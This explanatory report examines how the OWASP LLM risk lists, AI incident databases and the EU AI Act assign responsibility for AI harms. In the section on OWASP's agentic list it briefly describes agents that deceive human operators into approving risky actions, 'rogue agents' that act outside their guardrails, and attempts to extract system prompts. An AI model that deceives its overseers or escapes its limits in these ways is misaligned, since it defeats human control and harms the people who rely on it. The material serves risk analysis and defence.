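OWASP did not announce this as a merger. OWASP (2024) said it expanded the Excessive Agency entry because of the growing use of agents, which act with less human oversight. In their letter introducing the 2025 edition, the project's leaders mentioned the danger of unchecked permissions "in plug-in settings". Neither text explains what happened to the plugin entry, so the evidence for a partial merger is the overlap between its advice and the advice under Excessive Agency.

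Plugin authors are still responsible for some faults in the 2025 list. One example is an extension that should run a single command but fails to block others, which is a fault in the extension's own code. A company that writes extensions for its own application has the same work to do under either heading, so the change matters most when the plugin's author and the application builder are different companies.

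A good argument for concentrating on permissions is that an application builder usually cannot repair another company's plugin but can refuse to let it delete files. This limit works even if the plugin has undiscovered flaws. The drawback is that every builder must set the limits separately, whereas the plugin's author could fix a flaw once for all users.

OWASP also now expects less of the person supervising the system. In 2023 the Excessive Agency entry recommended human approval of "all actions", but in 2025 it recommended approval only for high-impact ones. This spares the user many routine confirmations, but the application builder now has to decide, as part of the design, which actions count as high-impact.

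Some other organisations have adopted the focus on permissions. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, part of Google's official guidance, warns against giving a model excessive agency within an app. Others still use the old category. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has a catalogue entry called *Insecure Plugin* that treats insecure plugins as a threat and cites OWASP's 2023 heading. But the entry recommends restricting the plugins' permissions, much as Excessive Agency does. RAND, an American research organisation, also lists "Insecure Plugin Design" beside a server-security measure in a table. None of these documents shows whether plugin authors became more or less careful after 2024.

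### Model theft as a kind of overuse

OWASP's *LLM10*, the 2023 entry on "Model Theft", covered several ways to steal a model. An outsider could break into the company's systems and take the model's files, an employee could leak them, or someone could imitate the model by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. The entry addressed model owners: "Organizations and researchers must prioritize robust security measures to protect their LLM models".

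OWASP combined these risks with denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system until it slows down or fails. According to OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the common weakness is that an application lets users run the model excessively and without control. This can make the service unavailable, run up the owner's computing bill or let someone copy the model's behaviour.

The shared explanation works for imitation, because collecting enough answers takes many requests. But a thief who copies the model file from a company's storage doesn't need to send any requests, so the explanation doesn't cover that kind of theft. The 2023 examples began with the break-in and the employee's leak, and neither appears in the 2025 examples or scenarios.

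The model owner's duty survived in the list of mitigations. The last three of the fifteen tell organisations to restrict access to stored models and training environments, keep a central inventory of models, and control how models go into use. Other measures became weaker or disappeared:

- In 2023 OWASP recommended regular audits of who had accessed the stored models. The 2025 entry recommends monitoring the use of computing resources, which might not reveal an employee copying a file.
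- The 2023 advice to track and verify suppliers is gone from the entry, as is a brief call for tighter physical security.

An engineer who works through all fifteen mitigations would still protect the model from theft, but one who first checks the title and definition to see whether the entry applies might never read them. A company that runs its own model for a small staff, on computers it already owns, may see little danger of runaway use and skip the entry, missing the instructions for preventing theft. There is no evidence of how often this happens, or that any company relaxed its security because of the merger.

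The merger makes more sense for application builders who rent a model. They don't hold the model's files, so they could do little with much of the 2023 advice, but they can limit how many requests each customer makes. Model Theft had been an unusual entry for a list aimed mainly at these builders. Merging it into a problem they can control made the list more relevant to them but less explicit about the model owner.

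The old entry focused mainly on losses to the model's owner, such as money, reputation and competitive advantage, rather than on protecting the public. It also mentioned sensitive information inside the model and the use of a stolen copy to prepare further attacks. A RAND report on securing model weights, the learned numbers that encode a model's abilities, starts from a broader concern that keeping models from malicious actors becomes more important as they become more capable. OWASP's 2025 entry cites the RAND report and an article about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, but none of the entry's own examples involves a leak.

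Model theft and resource exhaustion did not have to be merged. OWASP's *Input threats*, from another of the foundation's projects, lists them as separate threats. In 2026 the LLM list shifted further towards cost. Invicti reports that the new Unbounded Consumption entry centres on attackers who can trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing. It recommends spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents. Invicti's summary does not mention model theft.

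### Who put the secret there

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The restaurant's chatbot might have one telling it to answer politely and discuss only the menu and opening hours. Users normally don't see these instructions, but they can sometimes get a model to reveal them.

OWASP added "System Prompt Leakage" in the 2025 edition because, its leaders said, many applications had assumed that system prompts were securely isolated. Real incidents had shown that developers could not count on this. In 2026 the entry became "Hidden Context Exposure", and Invicti quotes the new advice that practitioners should assume "hidden context is discoverable". The principle was therefore already present in the 2025 edition, published in 2024, and the 2026 edition applied it to much more material.

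SecureFlag, a company that teaches secure coding, says in its guide *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* that the wider category covers the system prompt, other developer instructions, documents the application retrieves for the model, and descriptions of the tools the model can use. It says developers "assemble" this context, so its definition includes the application builder's choices.

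The new name also changes what counts as the failure. "Leakage" suggests that a secret escaped, perhaps one the model should have withheld. Under the 2026 advice, the builder should not have given the model a secret at all. Little has gone wrong if a customer gets the restaurant's chatbot to repeat instructions that contain only rules about politeness. But the application builder makes a serious mistake by including the password to the booking system, even if no customer ever finds it.

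SecureFlag's severity scale follows this reasoning. An exposure can be informational when the context holds no secrets or security-relevant logic. It becomes critical when the context contains passwords, or when the application relies on hidden instructions to decide who may do what. The recommended remedy is to keep passwords out of the context and have ordinary software check each user's rights, regardless of the model's input.

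This advice places less responsibility on the model developer. Developers could train models to resist revealing their instructions, and that might help, but the application builder should not depend on it. The advice is sensible because the builder knows which information is sensitive and can remove it, while the model developer never sees most of other companies' prompts.

The wider category creates duties that a builder may find hard to fulfil alone. Retrieved documents often come from other departments, and a tool's description may come from the company that made the tool. SecureFlag advises keeping hints about users' roles and access rights out of those descriptions. The model needs the descriptions to use the tools, so the builder can't remove them and some exposure will remain. On a ready-made chatbot service, the restaurant itself, as the deployer, might type the booking password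 into a box marked "instructions". The company that designed the box could have warned against this.

### When the model becomes an actor

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for "agentic applications", which it said followed more than a year of work and drew on over 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The 2026 LLM list then set out how the two lists differ. According to Respan, the LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application. The agent list applies once the model is an actor, meaning it can use tools, remember earlier sessions and cause effects in other systems.

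The restaurant's chatbot is a component if it only answers questions about opening hours, but it fits the description of an actor if it also takes bookings, remembers regular customers and orders ingredients. The boundary is not sharp, and OWASP recommends reading both lists. Excessive Agency stayed on the LLM list even though it is about tools and actions, and its 2026 version refers readers to the agent list for systems that fit the actor description.

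Calling an AI an "actor" could shift blame to it, as calling it an "artist" did in Epstein and colleagues' experiment. But OWASP uses the word to help engineers choose a list, and its leaders still expect people to control AI systems. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition, Steve Wilson called for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". OWASP also took over a donated Agent Control Standard, meant to help organisations enforce such limits while an agent is running.

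A summary by felipepenha defines the ninth entry on the agent list, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", as "deceiving human operators into trusting the agent's outputs", so that they approve risky actions or disclose data. This resembles the old overreliance entry, but the person who trusts the system is now the victim of deception. The definition doesn't specify who should prevent this. An application builder could make an approval screen show exactly what the agent will do, and a deployer could give its staff enough time and training to check it.

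The entry also shows a weakness in human approval, a remedy for Excessive Agency. Approval protects a system only if the person can recognise a bad request. An employee who approves hundreds of actions a day based on an agent's own summaries has little control over them, yet is on record as having approved each one. This fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because the employee may be blamed for a decision that the system's design made difficult to get right.

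The tenth entry, "Rogue Agents", covers a loss of control, or unsafe behaviour that emerges in the agent and leads it to "act outside of its established guardrails or design". The definition doesn't involve a deceived person. It identifies the agent's conduct as the problem and again doesn't assign responsibility for fixing it. A deployer may be best placed to stop the agent and withdraw its access, and the application builder can make both possible. But if the behaviour comes from the model's training, only the model developer can correct it at the source.

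## How AI incident databases record who was responsible

AI incident databases record harms that have reportedly happened, rather than possible risks like those on OWASP's lists, so their editors have to name the companies and people involved. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is one of the largest. Sean McGregor started it with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI and modelled it on the databases that help airlines learn from one another's accidents. Its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incident numbers close to 1,700 in September 2026.

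The AIID relies on public documents, mostly news articles, whereas aviation databases draw on investigations by specialist teams. Anyone can submit an article through a web form. An editor attaches each article to an incident and writes a title and a short neutral description.

### Who goes in which field

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If so, the event does not belong in the database. The harm must also exceed ordinary inconvenience, so the restaurant's wrong opening hours would probably not qualify. Editors also usually leave out false answers that nobody relied on. Most misinformation incidents in the database therefore involve someone who acted on the false output, and an editor could describe many of them equally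 well as overreliance.

Each incident has four fields for the parties and the technology.

| Field | Who or what belongs there |
|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Whoever built, trained, supplied or materially produced the AI technology |
| Alleged deployer | Whoever selected, operated, implemented, authorised or intentionally used the system |
| Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties | People, groups, institutions or interests that suffered the harm or narrowly escaped it |
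| Implicated systems | The product or model, and the type of system it belongs to |

The database uses the word "alleged" because it relies on other people's reports. Editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" in titles unless a company has admitted the event or a court or regulator has made a formal finding. If a company settles a lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing, the wrongdoing remains "alleged". This is fair to the accused, but the fields often record untested accusations as a result.

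There is no field for a user at fault. A user who intentionally uses a system is recorded in the deployer field, along with employers, government agencies and attackers, while a user who suffers harm is recorded in the harmed field. In one recent entry, a former California police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. Under the current definitions, the officer and the police force that gave him access could both be deployers. A count of deployers would not show whether the main problem was a dishonest officer or a force that failed to check how staff used the system.

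*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes an earlier definition of deployers as the organisations or individuals "responsible for the intelligent system when it is deployed". That wording could have covered some users, but the current one includes them explicitly. Atherton and McGregor also specify that people who create deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) are deployers, not developers. In an AI Incident Database entry on alleged Russian disinformation during the 2024 US election, several of the accused are listed as both deployers and developers.

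Editors also may not use a system's style or popularity to guess which company made it. If a law firm files a brief with invented citations and does not disclose which tool it used, the firm goes in the deployer field and no company goes in the developer field. This rule prevents false accusations, but it also makes developers look less involved than they may have been.

Titles also emphasise some parties over others. The recommended pattern begins with a system, developer or deployer, followed by what it reportedly did. The title of the entry on the police officer has the officer as its subject. In another title, ChatGPT "was reportedly used" to plan a knife attack on three children in Zürich, with no mention of the attacker. In the road-safety experiments by Goddard and colleagues and by von Schneidemesser and Caviola, similar differences in emphasis shifted some blame between driver and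 pedestrian. Nobody appears to have tested how AIID titles affect readers.

### Misuse or a security failure

Atherton and McGregor suggest that editors distinguish misuse, failure and security incidents, although one event can fit more than one category. In undated slides hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, McGregor proposes reclassifying misuse as a security incident if a company runs the model itself and the model was not supposed to fulfil the request.

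Suppose a scammer gets a chatbot to write a fraudulent email. If the chatbot had no rule against this, the event is misuse, and attention falls on the scammer. If it had such a rule, the event is also a failure of the company's safeguards, which makes sense because the company promised a protection that did not work. But a company with many rules could then have more security incidents than a careless competitor with none, even if their users do the same things.

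### What each scheme treats as the cause

The AIID also hosts several taxonomies, which annotators use to classify incidents after editors have added them to the database. The first came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to the AIID's *CSETv0* page, two annotators classified each incident independently before a further review. The totals in the page's fields suggest that the annotators classified about 100 incidents.

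The CSETv0 field "Party responsible for AI system" recorded whoever had operational control of the system, or control over those who did. A company that sold a faulty product and left the customer to run it would not necessarily count as responsible, though it would appear in a separate field for developers. Google appeared most often in both fields, with 19 incidents as the responsible party and 18 as the developer.

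The scheme had three categories of cause, all "within" the AI system. In specification failures (45 incidents), the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator wanted. In robustness failures (35), the system became unsafe because its surroundings or inputs changed. In assurance failures (16), people could not adequately monitor or control the system. Annotators could not choose a rushed launch or an untrained user as the cause, though either might have led to any of the three kinds of failure. They classified 72 incidents as accidents and only four as deliberate or expected.

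CSET later replaced this scheme with CSETv1, which it adapted from the general framework in its *Adding structure to AI Harm*. Annotators now decide whether the technology's behaviour can be linked to the harm, and can answer "maybe". They also record whether a specific person or organisation that suffered the harm could in theory be identified, according to the AI Incident Database's field definitions. These questions establish whether an AI system harmed someone, but not who controlled the system.

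The other schemes on the AIID record different information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) divides them into taxonomies of causes and taxonomies of harms.

| Scheme | What annotators record | Where it can place the cause |
|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 | Severity, developer, responsible party, intent, type of failure | The AI system's specification, robustness or assurance |
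| CSETv1 | Type of harm, who suffered it, link to the technology | The technology's behaviour, if linked to the harm |
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical failure | A technical fault, such as biased data |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity, intent and timing | A human, an AI system or "other" |
| MIT domain taxonomy | One or more of 24 kinds of risk | Not specified in general, though some headings imply a cause |

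GMF annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". This is useful because news articles seldom explain the engineering, but a fault marked "potential" is still classified as technical. The scheme helps engineers find similar breakdowns, but is much less useful for judging whether a hospital should have bought the system.

### The MIT taxonomy's "Other" category

Researchers at MIT and elsewhere built the AI Risk Repository's two taxonomies by collecting risks from existing lists and sorting them. The August 2024 version, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), defined the entity "Other" as some other reason or an ambiguous one. The March 2026 version lists interaction between humans and AI under "Other".

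| | August 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | 43 | 74 |
| Risks extracted | 777 | 1,725 |
| Caused by AI | 51% | 42% |
| Caused by humans | 34% | 38% |
| Other | 15% | 21% |

The change gives annotators a suitable category for failures such as overreliance, which require both a persuasive system and a trusting person. Without it, an annotator might choose "human" or "AI" only because either is more informative than "ambiguous". Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning risks to humans or AI is still a simplification, because many risks arise from the interaction between them.

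The percentages describe how risk lists presented risks. They do not measure how often harm occurred or show that people have started to blame AI less. The number of risks more than doubled between the versions, so the new documents could account for the whole shift. The revised definition of "Other" may also have contributed, and the published totals are not enough to separate the two effects.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the taxonomy to choose remedies, with training requirements for risks attributed to human decisions and technical standards for those attributed to AI. A risk's category would then lead to a duty. This advice is too simple because the "human" category includes both a user who trusts a wrong answer and an executive who releases an unsafe model to beat a competitor. Training might help the user, but the executive may already understand the danger.

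In the domain taxonomy, "False or misleading information" and "Overreliance and unsafe use" are separate subdomains, and a risk can belong to more than one. MIT's annotators can therefore record both ideas that OWASP had to fit under one title.

### Definitions that leave the party open

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs its own monitor of AI incidents reported in the news. It defines an incident as an event where the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

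The three words refer roughly to the developer, to the deployer or user, and to the system. Because the definition joins them with "or", an event can qualify before anyone has decided which applies. This suits a monitor that has to sort news quickly, but an event's inclusion does not show who was at fault.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. If a worker cuts the power just before a robot would have hit someone, the event is a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but the AIID counts it as an incident because its definition includes near harm. If the robot's own safety system had stopped it, the AIID would usually not count a near harm, so a developer whose safeguard works generally avoids an entry. Laws that require companies to report incidents use narrower definitions.

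AIAAIC, a third repository, covers AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies. Its definition of an incident includes disruptions and crises that become public and could cause harm, even if they have not yet. Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) listed "Operator(s)" as AIAAIC's field for responsible parties. AIAAIC now records developers and deployers separately, so readers can tell a company that made a system from one that ran it.

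AIAAIC's extended taxonomy sorts harms into nine main categories and 69 subcategories (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*). Classifying by harm draws attention to the people affected, including those who never used the system. Annotators do not have to decide who was at fault, so two who disagree about the cause of a wrongful arrest can still file it under the same heading.

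### The Air Canada chatbot under three schemes

A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false answer about refunds, and the case shows how much the choice of classification scheme matters. The classifications below illustrate how the schemes' definitions could apply and are not official labels.

| Scheme | Likely classification | Party it points to |
|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 | Responsible party: Air Canada. Intent: accident. Cause: specification, because the answer contradicted the airline's policy | The deployer |
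| GMF | Goal: answering customers' questions. Method: potentially a language model. Failure: potentially hallucination | Nobody; it identifies a technical fault |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity: AI. Intent: unintentional. Timing: after deployment | The AI system |

All three could be correct, but only CSETv0 identifies the party that had to pay. The GMF labels are uncertain because the chatbot may not have used a language model. If it had repeated an outdated script, the label "hallucination" would be wrong, and the failure would be that nobody had updated the script.

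Annotators could disagree about the MIT label. One might choose "human" because the airline decided to publish unchecked answers, or "other" because the harm required both a false answer and a customer who believed it. "AI" fits the most direct description of the event, but it also resembles the defence the tribunal rejected, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Although the label describes the cause of the harm rather than legal liability, a chart that attributes the harm to "AI" would leave out the airline.

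### Who appears in the records

Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AIID as of 10 March 2025. In almost 45% of incidents the developer and deployer were the same organisation, and 68% of those incidents involved a large technology company. Both parties were known in 71.5% of all incidents, which leaves only about 27% in which they were known and different. These cases can best show how responsibility divides between a developer and a separate deployer.

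Neither party was known in 9.4% of incidents, and 80% of those involved deepfakes. Someone had usually shared the material anonymously on social media. Richards and colleagues point out that the platforms helped hide the people responsible by letting them post under false names, yet public debate focused on punishing the perpetrators. The database's categories have a similar gap, because they count a platform as a deployer only if it operated the AI itself and place one that merely carries a deepfake under implicated systems.

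They also sorted the people and things harmed into overlapping groups. Members of the public who could not reasonably avoid the system were harmed in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%. When a large technology company was both developer and deployer, users were among those harmed in 76% of cases. These figures are a useful counterweight to labels such as "user error", since they show users mainly as victims. But the coding did not record whether a harmed user had also made a mistake.

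Some journalists looked beyond the driver when a car's driver-assistance system failed, although Elish's theory of the moral crumple zone suggests that drivers take the blame. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, one journalist asked why Tesla was allowed to provide a system it admitted was unfinished. Richards and colleagues found this kind of criticism in coverage of a group of crashes involving emergency vehicles. Journalists may have criticized Tesla because the crashes kept happening. The report described this one as the third of its kind, and a pattern across several drivers is hard to attribute to one person's inattention.

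### How companies answered for incidents

In 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) began tagging reports as "responses", which they defined as official public statements about an incident by an entity allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. An AIID page gives the example of a Facebook report on removing hundreds of accounts involved in a manipulation campaign. The report counted as a response because Facebook described the incident and what it had done about it, although the company did not explain how it would prevent another.

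Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports across 48 incidents and concluded that 97% of the reports, all but five, did not meet the definition. The paper gives the total as 64 in another place, but 163 is almost certainly correct, because 158 out of 163 is 97%, while 59 out of 64 is 92%.

Many of the other reports described reactions by victims, parents, campaigners or lawmakers. Some quoted a company that had answered a journalist or regulator without making an official statement, and these indirect answers often blamed someone else:

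- A hospital's use of a sepsis prediction algorithm revealed much higher error rates than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer said customers could tailor the model to their own practice, which moved attention to the hospitals that deployed it.
- *Sports Illustrated* faced accusations of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names. A spokesperson for its publisher said an outside company had supplied the articles and given assurances that humans had written them.

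Richards and colleagues do not count how many answers shifted blame, so their examples show that it happens but not how often. Shifting blame does not prove bad faith, because a hospital that changes a model's settings may really cause some of its errors, and a publisher may have been deceived. The statements do not show what the developer had told its customers about safe settings, or whether the publisher had checked its supplier's assurances.

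The official statements contained little technical detail. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016, the company called Twitter the "logical place" to test the chatbot with a massive group of users in a blog post. Richards and colleagues argue that this wording presented a disputed choice as a natural next step. In another incident, where Microsoft's technology harmed an organisation rather than individual users, the company opened an investigation within a month. This suggests that organisations can demand more than individuals, but the comparison is based on very few cases.

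### Why a known culprit may go unanswered

Richards and colleagues conclude that knowing who was responsible does not make a response more likely. Incidents in which the developer was also the deployer made up 45% of the database but 33% of incidents with tagged responses. Incidents in which neither was known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with tagged responses.

In the second comparison, no developer or deployer was known in the anonymous cases, so the responses came from other people. In one case, which involved fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school, parents, police, the school and lawmakers all reacted. The comparison therefore does not show that anonymous wrongdoers were more accountable. The numbers are also small, since 33% and 29% of 48 incidents are about 16 and 14. They support the narrower conclusion that the lack of anyone to hold accountable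 can provoke a strong public reaction.

The sample also depends on journalists, who favour surprising or controversial events, and almost all the reports are in English. A few people submitted hundreds of reports each, and the most active were editors of the database. One submitter said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. The number of reports therefore does not measure public attention, and Richards and colleagues do not claim that their percentages describe AI harms in general.

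### A wider meaning of "response"

The AIID has since broadened its definition of a response. Atherton and McGregor now include any concrete action taken because of an incident to investigate, contain, correct, compensate, regulate or litigate, so regulators and courts can respond as well as developers and deployers. Some reports that failed the test in 2025 would pass today, so the number of valid responses could rise even if no company becomes more willing to answer for its systems.

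The definition of a response can greatly change how many incidents appear to have one. In a newer study, *When AI Fails, What's Next*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, with one news article for each. They used a language model to extract the actions that followed each incident and sort them into 32 subcategories. They found at least one action in 1,136 of the 1,200 AIID entries, or about 95%, whereas Richards and colleagues had found tagged responses in 5% of incidents in the same database.

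The two figures are compatible because the studies counted different things. Editors had tagged responses only since 2023 and were officially looking for statements by developers and deployers. Popchanovska and colleagues included lawsuits, police investigations, promises and sometimes general safety advice. Depending on which study they cite, someone could argue that AI harms are almost always or almost never ignored.

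The taxonomy's "Avoidance and Denial" category covers companies that reject responsibility, deny the harm, refuse to act or stay silent about a known problem. It applied to between 3.3% and 4.4% of the 6,893 classified entries, depending on the database. Legal, regulatory or law-enforcement action appeared in 33.5% to 44.6% of entries.

The figure for denial is probably too low, because a company's silence seldom leads to a news article and the taxonomy's rules put its defence in court under litigation. Some labels are also doubtful. For example, the model classified an executive's remark to a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you", as denial. In a check of 100 articles, 86.7% of the extracted statements were faithful to the source. Most of the errors came from dropping words such as "allegedly", which matters for studies of blame because it presents accusations as facts.

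The category also cannot show how often companies blame users, because a company that says a customer misused its product would get the same label as one that says no harm occurred. Annotators would have to record whom, if anyone, the company blamed to distinguish the two.

### What the records can say about trends in blame

Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of the AI Incident Database (AIID) taxonomies to the full database. They see some value in having several, since each addresses a different question and reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. The database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) so sets criteria for admitting more. But a chart based on a partly applied taxonomy may show which incidents the annotators reached rather than how the causes of harm changed.

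The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, a separate project, comes closest to full coverage. It lists all AI incidents classified under the MIT taxonomies, with a confidence rating for each. Language models produce the ratings and can make mistakes, but even perfect ratings would not show whether blame had moved from developers to users, because the causal taxonomy labels both "human".

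The developer and deployer fields are a better source, but their meaning has changed too. Editors now prefer a description such as "scammers" to the tag "unknown" if the evidence supports one. As they correct old entries, the share of incidents with no known deployer could fall below the 9.4% that Richards and colleagues reported, even if nobody identifies any more scammers.

The way a database counts incidents can also affect who appears responsible. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeated failures of one model should count as one incident or many. If 50 law firms file briefs with citations invented by the same model, the AIID could record 50 incidents, each with a different deployer. The developer might not appear in any of them if the firms never disclosed which tool they used. In the totals, this would look like a problem with lawyers, although improving the model once might have prevented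 many of the errors.

To test whether blame has moved towards users, a researcher could sample incidents from each year and have several people reclassify them from the original articles. The classifiers would need a single scheme that separates users, deployers and developers, and records who made each accusation. The result would still describe blame in English-language news coverage, which may differ from what courts decide or what investigators would find.

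## From "user" to "deployer" in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a company that deploys an AI system has legal duties and may face fines for neglecting them. An entry in an incident database may allege that a company deployed a harmful system, but it places no duty on the company. Apart from a short list of bans, the Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as "high-risk", such as systems used to select job applicants or decide who gets a loan.

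Most of these rules apply to either the deployer or the provider. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, used the word "user" in the early drafts. The European Parliament replaced it with "deployer" during the negotiations.

### The same definition under a new word

The Commission published its proposal in 2021. The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, agreed its position in December 2022, and the Parliament approved its own on 14 June 2023, according to National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023). Yesiltuna (2026), a study of how to translate "deployer" into Turkish, compares the definitions in the three texts.

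| Institution | Term | Who counts | Personal, non-professional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | User | Any person, company, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority" | Excluded |
| Council | User | Any person or body "under whose authority the system is used" | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Parliament | Deployer | The same as in the Commission's definition | Excluded |

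The Parliament kept the Commission's definition and replaced only the term, and the final Act has almost the same wording. A bank that would have been a "user" under the 2021 proposal is now a "deployer", but changing the term did not by itself add anyone to the category. This makes the name's effect easier to isolate here than in OWASP's list, where "overreliance" was renamed and redefined at the same time.

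The old term, "user", was easy to misread. In ordinary English, the user of a credit-scoring system could be the clerk who types in the figures or the customer who applies on the bank's website, but the Commission meant the bank. The Parliament's committee on the environment and public health saw a similar problem in medicine, where doctors use a system and patients receive the results. It proposed a separate category of "end recipients" with their own right to information. The final Act refers to "affected persons" instead.

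"Deployer" makes this misreading less likely, since few people would say that a patient or a borrower deploys anything. The word also implies that an organisation chose to put a system to work, which might make the organisation seem more responsible for the results. No experiment appears to have tested whether people blame a "deployer" more than a "user". The law firm Orrick still describes deployers as "users" in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) for business readers.

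### Reasons for the change

One justification in the legislative record for replacing "user" with "deployer" is that the AI community used "deployer", and that "user" would create overlaps and contradictions with other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Yesiltuna calls this "accurate but incomplete". The GDPR does not define "user" and mentions it only three times, always in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose.

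Yesiltuna finds a stronger reason for the change in the EU's product-safety laws, several of which already had terms such as "user", "end user" or "professional user". For example, under the medical device rules, the user of a scanner is the nurse who operates it, but under the Commission's proposal, the user of the AI inside that scanner would have been the hospital. These reasons concern clarity and consistency, so they are not evidence that the Parliament chose "deployer" to shift blame.

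The Act has 24 official language versions, all equally authentic, and some of them put responsibility into the name itself.

| Language | Term | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | *deployer* | Borrowed from English |
| French | *déployeur* | Adapted from English |
| German | *Betreiber* | Operator |
| Croatian | *subjekt koji uvodi sustav* | Entity that introduces the system |
| Spanish | *responsable del despliegue* | Party responsible for deployment |
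| Dutch | *gebruiksverantwoordelijke* | Party responsible for use |

The Dutch translators first used *exploitant* for "deployer". Their final choice mirrors the Dutch term for a data controller, the party responsible for processing personal data under the GDPR. The German term for "deployer" can be misleading when translated back into English as "operator", because the English text uses "operator" for a wider category that also includes providers, importers and distributors. The German text calls that wider category *Akteur*.

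Dutch and Italian companies have the same duties under these different names. If the name alone changed behaviour, Dutch companies might take more care. Nobody appears to have compared them, and there is no record of compliance to study because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

### Which duties are new

The European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces the part of the Act that sets out the deployer's main duties. The 2021 proposal had a similar article for "users", so several of these duties are older than the term "deployer".

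| Duty of a deployer of a high-risk system | In the 2021 proposal for "users"? |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use | Yes |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | No; users only had to organise the oversight measures indicated by the provider |
| Ensure that input data under its control is relevant | Yes; the final Act also requires the data to be sufficiently representative |
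| Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk and report serious incidents | Yes, but reports went only to the provider or distributor; the final Act adds the authorities |
| Keep the system's automatic logs | Yes, for an appropriate period; the final Act sets a minimum of six months |
| Inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work | No |
| Inform people when the system makes or assists decisions about them | No general duty; only for a few technologies, such as emotion recognition |
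| Register the system's use, if the deployer is a public authority | No |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights, in certain cases (Article 27) | No |

EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal texts, shows the Parliament's amendments beside the Commission's proposal, so readers can distinguish changes in terminology from changes in duties. In a recital on banks, the Parliament replaced "users" with "deployers" in a sentence about monitoring high-risk systems but left the monitoring duty unchanged. In another recital, it added that deployers should report serious incidents to the authorities.

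The Council's 2022 text kept the word "user" and still added duties, requiring users to assign oversight to competent people and requiring public authorities to register. Stricter rules were therefore possible under the old name. The word "deployer" may have made some negotiators more willing to accept new duties, but there is no evidence that it did.

The oversight duty addresses part of the problem that Elish called the moral crumple zone. A bank cannot satisfy it just by naming an employee on a form, because that employee needs the training to recognise a bad decision and the authority to stop it. The employee uses the system under the bank's authority, so they are not a deployer. The bank could still blame the employee for a wrongful refusal, but a regulator could ask how the bank had prepared them.

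A deployer has to follow the provider's instructions and base its monitoring on them, so a provider could give its customers more work by writing demanding instructions. For instance, it might tell banks to have a person review every refused loan. Some of that work may be sensible, but the bank would then have to make up for a weakness that the provider might have been able to fix in the system.

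### The assessment of fundamental rights

Article 27 added a duty for deployers. Before first using certain high-risk systems, they must assess how the use could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems listed in an annex that either evaluate people's creditworthiness or assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

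A bank that uses a credit-scoring system would have to describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they may suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if a harm occurs, including how customers can complain.

The bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. In similar cases, the bank can rely on an earlier assessment, including one the provider made.

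The Parliament wanted this duty to cover a much wider range of deployers. Under the final version, an ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants usually does not have to carry out the assessment, even though the system is high-risk. The employer still has the duties in Article 26.

### People who use AI privately

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a holiday plan or a personal letter is not a deployer under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, and Article 2 separately exempts individuals from deployers' duties when their use is purely personal. Both provisions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

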